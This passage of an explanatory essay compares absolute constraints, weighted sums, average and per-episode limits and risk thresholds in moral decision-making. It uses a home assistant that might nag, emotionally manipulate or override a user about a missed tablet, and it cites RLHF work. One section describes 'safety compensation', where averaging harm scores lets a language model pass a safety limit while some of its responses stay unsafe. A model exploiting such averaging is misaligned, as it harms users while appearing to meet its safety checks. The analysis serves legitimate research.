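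The other weakness is that the best option tends to lie right on the limit. If a city requires a developer to include a set number of rent-stabilised flats in a new tower, the most profitable plan will probably include exactly that number, because each extra flat reduces profit and the developer gets nothing for exceeding the quota. Likewise, C has exactly 5 points of autonomy, which is the floor. If the designer lowered the floor to 3, the assistant would switch to D, which has exactly 3. With only a few options, the winner may be slightly above the limit, as C would be with a floor of 4.

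How much these weaknesses matter depends on the value. A person who kills nobody has fully met the constraint against killing and cannot do better on it. Better access to transport, however, is worth having even after a city has met its minimum. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a city can either let private companies maximise profit as long as they provide an agreed level of service to poor neighbourhoods, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but the companies have no reason to exceed the agreed service, while the agency will spend its whole budget on access if it can.

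Swapping the roles of health and autonomy has a similar effect. If the assistant maximises autonomy and health must be at least 4, it chooses B, the single reminder, instead of C. Choosing which value to constrain therefore partly determines which one will get only the minimum.

A value can also be wrongly treated as the objective. Car companies say they aim to build the safest cars, but Laufer and colleagues observe that a car is safest when parked. Companies also want speed, comfort and profit, so in practice safety is more like a constraint on those other goals. An assistant that puts autonomy first has the same problem, because it protects the user's freedom best by never mentioning the tablet.

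A modeller can treat the same value as both a constraint and a weighted objective. The assistant could require 5 points of autonomy and then compare the remaining options by a weighted sum of both values. With equal weights, it would choose B, which has 4 points more autonomy than the minimum. This makes both complaints much weaker, although the designer now has to defend a weight as well as a minimum.

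### Constraints with a price

An absolute constraint can have terrible results when enough is at stake. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether one may violate a right to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists say one may, but only once the harm that the constraint would allow reaches some level.

In the model, this means adding a penalty for breaking the constraint. The penalty can be fixed, so that every option below the floor loses the same number of health points, or it can grow with the size of the breach. The table below uses a fixed penalty of 3 and a sliding penalty of 1 for each point below the autonomy floor of 5.

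| Option | Health | Points below floor | Score at fixed price | Score at sliding price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: reminders every ten minutes | 6 | 0 | **6** | 6 |
| D: emotional appeal | 9 | 2 | 6 | **7** |
| E: alerts the carer | 10 | 5 | **7** | 5 |

With the fixed penalty, E scores highest, at 7, and C and D tie behind it. D can't win at any fixed penalty, because E incurs the same penalty and does more for health. Once the assistant is willing to break the rule, it has no reason to stop at a small breach. If the fixed penalty is above 4, the assistant keeps the rule and chooses C. With a sliding penalty, C wins when the penalty per point is above 1.5, D when it is between a third and 1.5, and E when it is below a third. The sliding penalty is better suited to autonomy, since a constraint should still count in favour of the milder breach even when the assistant breaks it.

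Setting the threshold correctly is harder. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", additions with no connection to the theory they are meant to save. Suppose the threshold for killing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. The killing is then forbidden if it would save 999 people but allowed if it would save 1,000, and it is hard to see why one more person should make so much difference.

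Part of this objection applies to any method of weighing. A weighted sum switches from B to D when the weight on health passes 6/11, and 6/11 isn't special either. The switch isn't troubling, because the two options tie at that point, so someone who gets the weight slightly wrong loses little. A threshold deontologist can say the same if the threshold marks the point where the lives at stake balance the wrong of killing. On this account, the 999 lives counted all along but didn't quite outweigh that wrong.

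That reply treats the right as a very heavy weight that other considerations can outweigh. Some threshold deontologists would reject it, because they think that below the threshold the lives don't weigh against the right at all. They then have to explain why 999 lives have no force and 1,000 are decisive, and Alexander's charge looks fair against them. People's judgements about particular cases might show where they would draw the line, but wouldn't explain why one more life makes that difference.

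A constraint that can be breached for a large enough gain is no longer absolute, but it still differs from an ordinary weight. The assistant still gets no credit for autonomy above 5, and an agent with a constraint against killing still counts only the killings it commits. The designer now has to say how much health would justify a breach.

Nozick considered a different price, one paid to the victim. In a chapter on risk, he allowed some violations without consent as long as the violator compensates the person fully. The constraint then protects the person's welfare:

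welfare of B after the act ≥ welfare of B without it

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this creates a problem for anyone who opposes paternalism, as Nozick did. If calling the carer leaves the user better off overall, it meets the constraint without any compensation, even though the user didn't want the carer called. Later in the book, Nozick returned to the view that rights protect a person's choices. A designer who wants to stop the assistant from overruling the user should therefore limit how far it overrides their choices, because a limit on harm would permit E.

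### Are rights "optimisation requirements"?

Lawyers have a version of this dispute. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy distinguishes rules, which people either follow or break, from principles, which require that something be realised as far as the facts and competing principles allow. He calls principles "optimisation requirements" and argues in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (2003) that constitutional rights are principles.

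On Alexy's account, courts test in three steps whether an interference with a right is proportionate. The measure must help to achieve its aim, no equally effective measure may interfere less, and the aim must be important enough to justify the interference. He points out that the first two steps are tests of Pareto efficiency. His *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives two examples from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One law required falconers to pass a shooting examination, and the Court struck it down because the examination did nothing to improve falconry. Another law banned sweets made of puffed rice, including Easter rabbits, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Court held that a label would protect shoppers equally well and restrict the makers less, which means that, in Pareto terms, the label dominated the ban.

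When neither option dominates, the court has to weigh. Alexy's rule is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He writes the comparison as a ratio:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I is how seriously a decision would interfere with each principle, A is the principle's importance in the abstract, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. He suggests scoring a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. The first principle prevails if the ratio is above 1, and the second prevails if it is below 1. A ratio of 1 is a stalemate, and the state is free to decide either way.

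In one case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* described a paraplegic reserve officer as a "born Murderer" and later as a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It thought that "born Murderer" harmed the officer moderately at most, because the magazine gave many people such joke surnames. If the principles are equally important and the facts equally certain, the ratio is 4/2, or 2, so the magazine shouldn't have to pay for that phrase. The Court judged "cripple" to be humiliating and the harm serious. The ratio is then 4/4, and the Court let that part of the award stand.

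The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues against balancing rights because it reduces them to goals among other goals, so they lose their strict priority and a "fire wall" collapses. He also thinks judges have no rational standard for the weighing and fall back on habit or arbitrary preference. In his view, a court that balances can report its result but can't show that the result is right.

Alexy answers that the judges in the *Titanic* case gave reasons for each rating, and that anyone can assess those reasons. On the fire wall, he says that a right grows disproportionately stronger as interference with it gets worse, until hardly anything can justify the interference.

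Alexy has the stronger argument about arbitrariness. If an insult is humiliating, that is a good reason to call it serious, and a judge who rated it light would need to explain why. But such reasons don't establish that a serious harm to free speech equals a serious harm to someone's dignity. Alexy thinks the constitution provides the common point of view for comparing them.

Habermas is right that balancing removes the fire wall around rights, though. On the three-step scale, no interference with a right scores above 4, and a serious reason on the other side also scores 4. If the two sides are equal in importance and certainty, the result is a stalemate, and the state may go ahead. Alexy acknowledges that a principle could have infinite abstract weight, but it would then be an absolute constraint, which would restore the wall only by exempting the right from balancing.

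Ralf Poscher, a critic of Alexy, suggests that a right might instead guarantee a minimum. Alexy replies that a court would then have to uphold a serious interference for a trivial reason, as long as the minimum was untouched. This is the first weakness that Laufer and colleagues describe, and the example of the assistant that nags for a tenth of a point shows why it matters. Alexy's reply is a good objection to having only a minimum, but a constitution can combine a minimum with weighing. Alexy himself accepts that Germany's ban on the death penalty is a strict rule.

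Some rules that look strict give way in practice. The German constitution sets no limit on the freedom to choose a profession, so read literally, it would let people who never passed a law examination demand admission to the bar. The Constitutional Court found this implausible and balanced the right anyway. In *Resuscitation of a Phantom?* (2020), Poscher again disputes Alexy's division of norms into two kinds. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* objects that Alexy's theory misdescribes how the Court reviews legislation, even if it fits other cases.

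### When no option is allowed

Adding constraints can rule out every option. Suppose the designer requires at least 5 points of autonomy and at least 7 of health. A, B and C meet the autonomy floor but not the health floor, D and E meet the health floor but not the autonomy floor, and F meets neither. The feasible set is empty, so the problem has no solution. If the assistant's program stops when it finds no solution, the assistant says nothing tonight, which has the same effect as choosing A.

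In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) call a case like this, where no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, a moral conflict. Their robot sets some values aside until it can satisfy the rest. It should set aside as few as possible, so it never chooses a plan if another satisfies all the same values and at least one more. This is dominance applied to rules, and it eliminates the alarm. But giving up the health floor and giving up the autonomy floor each break one rule, so the method doesn't choose between them. Grandi and colleagues recognise that counting rules can give absurd results, since a robot that must either kill someone or leave a door open would break one rule either way. They therefore rank the values and use the lower ones only to break ties.

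If autonomy ranks higher, the assistant keeps the autonomy floor and gives up the health floor. But A, B and C all miss the health floor, so a pass-or-fail rule can't distinguish between them, and the assistant has to measure how far each option falls short. C misses the health floor by 1 point, D misses the autonomy floor by 2, B misses the health floor by 3, and the others miss by 5 or more in total. C comes closest to meeting both floors if a missing point of health is as bad as a missing point of autonomy.

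Prohibitions alone rarely cause this difficulty, because an assistant that does nothing will usually avoid lying, nagging and calling the carer. The conflict above arises because the health floor requires the assistant to achieve something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that duties covering every harm a person could have prevented are so broad that they keep conflicting, since saving one person can mean failing to save another.

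Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that choosing the best option in a moral conflict doesn't cancel the obligation a person has failed to meet. They may have acted rightly and still have reason for regret. An optimisation model has no obvious place for this, because it stops once it has found an option. Recording which constraints that option breaks would help. When the assistant picks B over D in the ordinary case, the user gets less health than they might have had, but the assistant hasn't broken a rule. If it calls the carer after promising not to, it owes the user at least an explanation, even if calling was the best thing it could do.

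Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that dilemmas don't show that moral rules are inconsistent, because rules are consistent if a person could obey them all in some circumstances. Grandi and colleagues similarly distinguish values that conflict in one situation from values that would conflict in every possible situation. For Marcus, people who have faced a dilemma have a reason to arrange their lives so that they meet fewer. The designer could have asked the user last week whom to contact about a missed tablet. Tonight's list might then have included a phone call from the daughter, which the user had already agreed to. The call would have scored 8 for health and 8 for autonomy, meeting both floors.

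## Must a constraint hold in every case or only on average?

When the autonomy floor of 5 applied to a single evening, the home assistant chose to remind the user every ten minutes (C). The user will probably miss tablets on other evenings too, so the designer could instead require autonomy to average at least 5 over all of them. The assistant would then make an emotional appeal (D) on most evenings, although D scores only 3 for autonomy.

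### Constrained decision processes

Engineers usually write such limits into a decision process, a model of choice over several steps. At each step the agent is in some state, such as "tablet missed, user upset", and takes an action. The action earns a reward and, together with chance, affects which state comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may be partly random. In a multi-objective decision process, each step yields a separate reward for each objective.

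A constrained decision process has one quantity to maximise and a limit on at least one other:

maximise 𝔼[total reward], subject to 𝔼[total cost] ≤ d

The totals cover one episode, a full run of the process. The symbol 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and d is the limit. The same form can express a floor. If the cost of an option is 10 minus its autonomy score, an average cost of at most 5 means an average autonomy score of at least 5.

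The limit is therefore an average constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of constraint as the standard definition of safety in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error, and points out that it doesn't keep every run within the limit. The paper also proves that, with high probability, the policies its method chooses during learning keep the average cost within the limit, but a single run can still go well over.

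A per-case constraint has to hold within each episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a probability:

P(total cost ≤ d) = 1

Average constraints are popular partly because they are easier to compute with. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), standard linear programming can quickly find the best policy under an average constraint, as long as the policy may randomise. For the other common kinds of constraint, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. McMahan's algorithm avoids this difficulty by letting the policy exceed the limit by a small margin. With only six options and one evening, computational difficulty doesn't matter, so the designer can choose the kind of constraint on moral grounds.

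### Meeting the floor with a lottery

Suppose the assistant gives a single reminder (B) with probability p and otherwise makes an emotional appeal (D). Average autonomy is then

9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p

which reaches 5 when p is 1/3. Average health is 4/3 + 9 × 2/3, or about 7.33. No other mixture of the six options does better while meeting the average floor, and C, the best single option that meets it, gives only 6.

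However, on two evenings in three, the user gets an emotional appeal and 3 points of autonomy, which is 2 points below the floor. The average constraint still holds because each evening with a single reminder is 4 points above the floor, which offsets two evenings with an emotional appeal.

Constraints that must hold only on average commonly lead to random choices. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that the best policy in a constrained decision process may have to randomise, and that ruling out randomness can make the results much worse. It also notes that randomness is often hard to defend in practice. If a company chooses at random what each visitor to its website sees, it will have trouble explaining or answering for the result. The user's daughter could reasonably ask why the assistant played on her father's feelings on Tuesday but not on Monday,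 and the only reason would be a random number.

A fixed rota of one evening of B followed by two of D would remove the randomness, but it would still meet the floor only on average and fall below it on individual evenings just as often.

Sometimes an average constraint lets outcomes vary more without improving the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which moving left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and moving right ends the damage. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy moves left five times and then right, for a reward of 5. If damage must only average at most 5, a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 at every step is also optimal, with the same average reward of 5. But about a sixth of its runs do no damage, and about a third do more than 5 units. Unlike this random policy, which needs no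 memory, the policy that always stops at 5 has to count its moves.

### What does the floor cost?

The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, turns the constraint into a price. It adds λ points of health for each point by which average autonomy exceeds the floor, and subtracts λ for each point by which it falls short:

L = 𝔼[health] + λ(𝔼[autonomy] − 5)

This can be rearranged as

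L = 𝔼[health + λ × autonomy] − 5λ

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a given λ the assistant ranks policies by a weighted sum in which a point of autonomy is worth λ points of health.

The right λ has to make B and D equally good. If B had the higher total, the assistant could raise L by choosing B more often, and the lottery wouldn't be the best policy for that λ. The totals are 4 + 9λ for B and 9 + 3λ for D, which are equal when λ = 5/6. Both options then total 11.5, while C totals about 10.2 and the others less.

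This λ is also the shadow price of the floor, which is how much the objective would gain if the floor were one unit lower. With a floor of 4 instead of 5, the assistant could make the emotional appeal on five evenings in six, and average health would rise from 7.33 to 8.17, a gain of 5/6. A weighted sum that puts 6/11 on health and 5/11 on autonomy has the same exchange rate, and those are the weights at which B and D tied earlier.

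An average constraint therefore acts as a weight, and neither can select C, because C lies in a dent in the Pareto front. For any average floor between 3 and 9, the best policy mixes B and D.

The amount of health lost for each point of autonomy depends on where the average floor is. Between 9 and 10, raising the floor by a point loses 4 points of health, because the assistant has to replace single reminders with silence. Below 3, raising it by a point loses only a third of a point. A designer who hasn't settled on a floor could use these figures to see how much health each option would lose. With a per-case floor, health changes in jumps here. Lowering the floor from 5 to 4 gains nothing, but lowering it to 3 gains 3 points of health, because D becomes available.

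An average constraint also differs from a fixed weight when the stakes change. If the emotional appeal (D) scored 9,000 for health, a weight of 6/11 on health would select it every evening. The average floor would allow it on at most five evenings in seven, with silence (A) on the other two, and the shadow price would rise to about 1,286. So the average constraint limits how often the assistant uses D, however much good D does, but never excludes it.

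Even with the right λ, optimising L doesn't single out the lottery. When λ is 5/6, L is the same for B every evening, D every evening and any mixture of the two, a kind of tie that the 2020 post stresses. Yet B every evening wastes health, and D every evening breaks the average floor. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of goals, including constrained decision processes, can't be expressed as a fixed reward for each state and action.

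Learning programs often get around this by adjusting λ as they go. Suppose λ rises by 0.01 for each point the evening's autonomy is below 5, and falls by 0.01 for each point above. When λ is just under 5/6, the assistant chooses D, and λ rises by 0.02. When λ is just over 5/6, it chooses B, and λ falls by 0.04. One evening of B cancels out two of D, so the assistant ends up choosing D twice as often as B without choosing at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* counts this switching as a failure because the program never settles on one policy, though that may not matter to someone who only cares about the long-run average.

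### Score the average, or average the scores?

The difference between the two kinds of constraint is one of order. Let u be a scalarisation, such as a weighted sum. A designer can average the scores over all episodes and then apply u, or apply u to each episode and then average the results:

SER = u(𝔼[scores])

ESR = 𝔼[u(scores)]

SER stands for "scalarised expected returns" and ESR for "expected scalarised returns". The table applies both criteria to the lottery between B and D. The last rule counts health only if autonomy is at least 5, and otherwise gives 0.

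| Rule | Lottery, SER | Lottery, ESR | B every evening | C every evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.17 | 6.17 | **6.5** | 5.5 |
| Product | 36.7 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Health, if autonomy is at least 5 | 7.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 6 |

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

𝔼[w₁f₁ + w₂f₂] = w₁𝔼[f₁] + w₂𝔼[f₂]

With other rules, the choice between SER and ESR can change the winner. The user's daughter, who multiplies health by autonomy, prefers the lottery to B under SER and B to the lottery under ESR. With the rule in the last row, the lottery beats C under SER because its average autonomy is exactly 5, which meets the floor. Under ESR, the lottery scores nothing on the two evenings in three that fall below the floor, so C ranks higher.

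### "Safety compensation" in language models

The same offsetting happens when companies train language models to be both helpful and safe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it "safety compensation". A separate program gives each response a harm score, and a response counts as safe if its score is 0 or less. If one response scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, so the language model meets an average limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe.

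SafeRLHF, an earlier method, limits the average cost. In a test on Llama3.2-3B, a small model, the average cost was −6.92, well within the limit, but only about 77% of the responses were safe. A later method replaces each cost below 0 with 0, so a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset a harmful answer to another. With this change, about 91% of the responses were safe, and the model was also slightly more helpful than before training.

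The cost program that judged these responses had also guided the training, so its scores may be too favourable to both methods. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated only 46% of responses safe with SafeRLHF and 69% with the alternative. The improvement therefore seems real, but GPT-4 still rated nearly a third of the alternative's responses unsafe. Training a model against a per-case constraint doesn't guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint in every case.

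The same trick works on the tablet example. An evening's shortfall is the number of points by which autonomy falls below 5, or 0 if it doesn't. B has a shortfall of 0 and D has one of 2, so the lottery's average shortfall is 4/3. If the designer requires the average shortfall to be 0, the assistant can never use D, because no evening has a negative shortfall to make up for it. This average constraint on the shortfall is therefore the same as a per-case constraint that autonomy be at least 5.

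Limiting breaches without banning them falls between the two requirements. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) considers limits on how often a policy goes over budget and on how far over it goes on average. If the assistant may go below the floor on one evening in ten, it should use C on nine evenings and call the carer (E) on the tenth, for an average health of 6.4. If the average shortfall may be at most 0.2, it should use D on the tenth evening instead, for an average of 6.3. A limit on frequency, like a fixed penalty, gives the assistant no reason to keep a breach small.

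In longer runs, it also matters whether the designer counts unsafe steps or unsafe runs. If a robot averages at most 0.1 unsafe steps per run, no more than one run in ten can contain any. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and notes that the two limits aren't equivalent. For example, if one run in twenty contained ten unsafe steps and the rest contained none, the robot would meet the limit on runs but break the limit on steps, because it would average 0.5 unsafe steps per run.

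### An experiment with four training methods

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared average and per-episode training in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights or avoids creatures. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking a rule earns points:

- In "No Killing", the agent must not kill harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
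- In "Sustainability", it may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- In "Proportional Force", it must not kill a hostile creature that was more than 5 tiles away.

They trained agents in four ways. The first method subtracts 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after the first or fourth violation. The second uses a weighted sum of game score and violations, with five different weights. The third, a Lagrangian method, limits the average number of violations per episode and adjusts the penalty for violations during training. The fourth uses ESR. It counts the game score only while the episode stays within a set limit on violations, and it shows the agent its running totals so it can tell how close it is to the limit. The study took 183 training runs, with three random starting points, or seeds, for each setting.

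The four methods' average results looked the same. An agent with no ethical training scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of "No Killing" episodes. Every method could bring violations close to zero by giving up 5 to 6 points, and their intermediate settings lay on the same frontier. Singh and colleagues expected this, because a weighted sum can reach any point on a frontier of averages.

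They then compared agents with similar average scores on "No Killing", over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of 1 per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, lightest weight | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

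The ESR agent kept to one kill in 99.6% of episodes and gave up no more score than the Lagrangian agent. The extra information about running totals doesn't explain this result, because when Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained with a weighted sum, those agents behaved much like the ordinary weighted-sum agents.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weighted sum, although Singh and colleagues call it generous because the weighted-sum agent had a higher score. Higher scores in this game go with more killing, so part of that agent's bad record comes from its light penalty. A weighted-sum agent that scored 32.9 averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes.

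The gap between ESR and the Lagrangian is also small on this dilemma. The ESR agent killed about 0.56 creatures per episode and the Lagrangian agent about 0.49. With three seeds, that difference may be chance, but nothing suggests that the ESR agent killed fewer creatures overall; it mostly avoided killing two in the same episode.

Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode does nothing for a creature killed in another. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that two deaths in one episode are worse than two deaths in separate episodes. If every death matters equally, the designer should reduce the total, and limiting the average is a reasonable way to do that. A per-episode budget makes more sense for wood, because a forest may recover from several light harvests but not from one heavy one.

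On "Sustainability" the gap was much larger. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the ESR agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent, although their scores were similar. The ESR agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did in 55%. The two ESR figures are hard to reconcile, because if a tenth of all episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth should average at least 2. Both could be correct if the seeds behaved very differently and the paper averaged their results, and one seed did collapse on this dilemma. Given this discrepancy, the size of the gap is less believable than its direction.

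"Proportional Force" did not distinguish between the methods, because even the agent with no ethical training hardly ever struck from a distance, so the constraint never had any effect. All the results come from one game, and the paper was still under review. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard safe-learning methods also have key limitations on its benchmark of ranked moral norms. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to Craftax, but it doesn't confirm that ESR solves it.

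When the rule was not to kill at all, the choice of method mattered much less. The strict ESR agent killed in almost no episodes and scored 30.9, while the agent with a simple penalty killed in about 1% of episodes and scored 31.8. This is expected, because an agent can't kill fewer than zero creatures, so it can't make up for kills in one episode by staying below the limit in another.

### Which harms average out?

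Singh and colleagues accept that averages are the right target for a power or bandwidth budget. If a data centre uses more electricity than planned today and less tomorrow, the total is the same and nobody is worse off. But in an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. This constraint must hold on every trip, because charge left over from other trips doesn't help a driver whose battery is empty.

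One system may need both kinds of limit. McMahan imagines a self-driving vehicle that must never exceed its fuel budget during a journey but has to limit its carbon dioxide only on average. An average limit seems right for carbon dioxide, because its effect on the climate depends on the total emitted and not on which journey produced it.

A constraint need only hold on average if a surplus in one case makes up for a shortfall in another, from the point of view of whoever suffers the shortfall. This is true of some of what the autonomy score measures. For example, a user who dislikes interruptions may not mind six reminders on Monday if there are none on Tuesday. Emotional manipulation seems different, because leaving the user alone on Tuesday doesn't undo having played on their guilt on Monday.

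Averaging over several people is harder to defend than averaging over one person's evenings. If the designer applies the floor on average autonomy to three users together, the assistant could give one user a single reminder every evening and make emotional appeals to the other two. Average autonomy would be 5, but those two users would never reach it. Nozick's objection to balancing between separate people applies, since the two get nothing in return for the third user's freedom.

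What a per-case constraint allows depends on what the designer counts as a case. If a case is a month of thirty evenings, a month with ten single reminders and twenty emotional appeals meets the required average exactly, so it satisfies the constraint. For the delivery truck that had to be fair to two clients, a case had to cover a series of deliveries, because no single delivery could be fair to both. But an emotional appeal can wrong the user in a few minutes, so a limit on such appeals should apply to each evening or each message.

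The designer can combine the two kinds of limit. Suppose the assistant must stay at or above 5 every evening and average at least 7 over the month. The per-evening floor rules out D and E, and the assistant should then give a single reminder on half the evenings and reminders every ten minutes on the other half. The user averages 5 points of health, which is 2.33 less than with the lottery, and never gets an emotional appeal.

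## Can an absolute constraint guide choices under risk?

So far, the home assistant has known whether each option breaks a constraint. Suppose its designer adds an absolute rule that it must never cause the user to take the tablet twice in one evening. The assistant relies on a sensor in the pillbox lid, which sometimes fails to register that the lid has opened. When the user seems to have missed the tablet, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have already taken it and would take another if reminded. Does the rule allow the assistant to remind them?

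If the second dose were certain, the rule would forbid the reminder, however much good the reminder did. But a rule about certain outcomes doesn't settle what to do when an outcome is only possible. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolutists, who think some kinds of act are always wrong, have no acceptable way to settle it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the argument to every theory in which one value has lexical priority over another.

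### Three ways to treat a risk

Let p be the probability that an act breaks the rule. There are three policies an absolutist could follow:

- Forbid the act whenever p is above 0, whatever good it would do.
- Forbid it absolutely only when p is 1, and otherwise allow it if the benefits are large enough.
- Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. Forbid the act absolutely when p is above t, and allow it below t if the benefits are large enough.

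The first policy forbids almost everything. As Huemer points out, any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so someone with an absolute duty to keep promises could never do anything. The home assistant could never mention the tablet, because even an excellent sensor can fail. The second policy makes the rule useless, since hardly anything is certain.

Huemer's main example is a criminal trial. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe believed that nothing could justify knowingly punishing an innocent person. A court can never be certain of guilt, so under the first policy it could never convict anyone. Under the second, it could punish a defendant who was almost certainly innocent if enough good came of it. A threshold lets the court convict when the chance of innocence is small. But a system that tries enough people will almost certainly punish some who are innocent, and the people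 who set it up know this. If knowingly punishing one innocent person is always wrong, setting up such a system seems wrong too.

Basing the rule on intentions doesn't avoid the problem of risk. It helps in some cases, since a pilot may be unsure whether his bombs will kill civilians but fairly sure that he doesn't intend them to. But someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, and the absolutist then has to say what probability of innocence makes the harm wrong.

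### When permitted risks add up

Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two independent acts each have a 4% chance of breaking the rule. The probability that at least one of them breaks it is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² = 0.0784

or 7.84%. The threshold therefore allows each act but forbids doing both. Philosophers call this a failure of agglomeration, because permission to do each act doesn't add up to permission to do the pair.

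Some failures of this kind are harmless. In another of Huemer's examples, a bomb disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off, so whether she may cut the blue wire depends on whether she has cut the red one. In the 4% case, each act has the same risk and the same benefits whether or not the agent does the other, so it is hard to see what makes the pair wrong.

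A duty to pursue something produces the reverse problem. Suppose a donor thinks one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any improvement in the lives of the poor, but will act on this only when the chance of a masterpiece is above 5%. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a 4% chance of producing one. Each grant alone is a mistake, because 4% is below the threshold and the money should go to the poor. Yet the donor should make both grants, because together they have a 7.84% chance of producing at least one masterpiece.

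A chance constraint in engineering has the same structure. It requires a design to meet a limit with at least a certain probability:

P(g(x) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − t

When t is 0, this is the per-case constraint of the previous section. If a machine has two parts that fail independently, each with a probability of 4%, each part meets a 5% limit but the whole machine does not. Engineers can specify whether the limit applies to each part or to the whole machine, and if it applies to the machine, they can allow each part a 2.5% probability of failure. They don't find this paradoxical, because the 5% is a tolerance that somebody chose for a particular system.

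An absolutist could also apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. With a limit of 5% a year, the assistant could give 51 reminders at a risk of 1 in 1,000 each, but the 52nd would take the total risk above 5%. It would then have to stay silent until the new year, even though the 52nd reminder is no more dangerous than the first.

This works even less well for courts. Suppose they convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is 1 in 20,000 if the threshold is 5%. A million convictions at that level could still include about 50 innocent people, so the risk for the whole series would far exceed the threshold. If each jury counts only its own risks, a jury that has already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury needs only 95%. Huemer reasonably thinks that a defendant's fate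 shouldn't depend on which jurors have served before.

Another reply limits the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Courts can meet this limit, because any particular citizen has only a small chance of being wrongly convicted. Huemer's counterexample sets the limit at 10% and gives a soldier two ways to end a war. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10% chance of dying, so the rule forbids the shot and allows the destruction of a city. Adding a limit on the expected number of victims would rule out destroying a city, but a large country's courts would probably exceed that limit.

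Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If breaking a rule for certain has weight W against an act, a probability p of breaking it should have weight p × W. Two equal risks then count twice as much as one. If a double dose is as bad as losing 2,000 points of health, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it counts as a loss of 2 points, which is less than the 4 points gained from a single reminder. This approach avoids all the difficulties above, but a large enough benefit could now justify causing a double dose for certain.

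### Why an infinite penalty fails

One way to keep the rule absolute is to give any outcome that breaks it a value of minus infinity. The expected utility of an act A is the expected value of its outcome O:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × u(O)

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) tests whether an absolute constraint can guide choices under risk by considering a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but each might cause a fatal reaction.

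| Choice | Probability of death | Infinite penalty | Separate scores for deaths and headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second drug | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third drug | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
| No drug | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The doctor should choose the third drug. But minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all four choices have the same expected value, and a doctor who maximises expected value may pick any of them, including letting the patient die.

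The infinite penalty is instead too strict when one option is free of risk. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend has a tiny chance of killing somebody, so its expected utility is minus infinity. Under this penalty, it would be better to let any number of people suffer headaches than to make the trip. A very large finite penalty would rank the drugs correctly and allow the drive, but enough headaches would then outweigh a death.

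### Ignoring small risks

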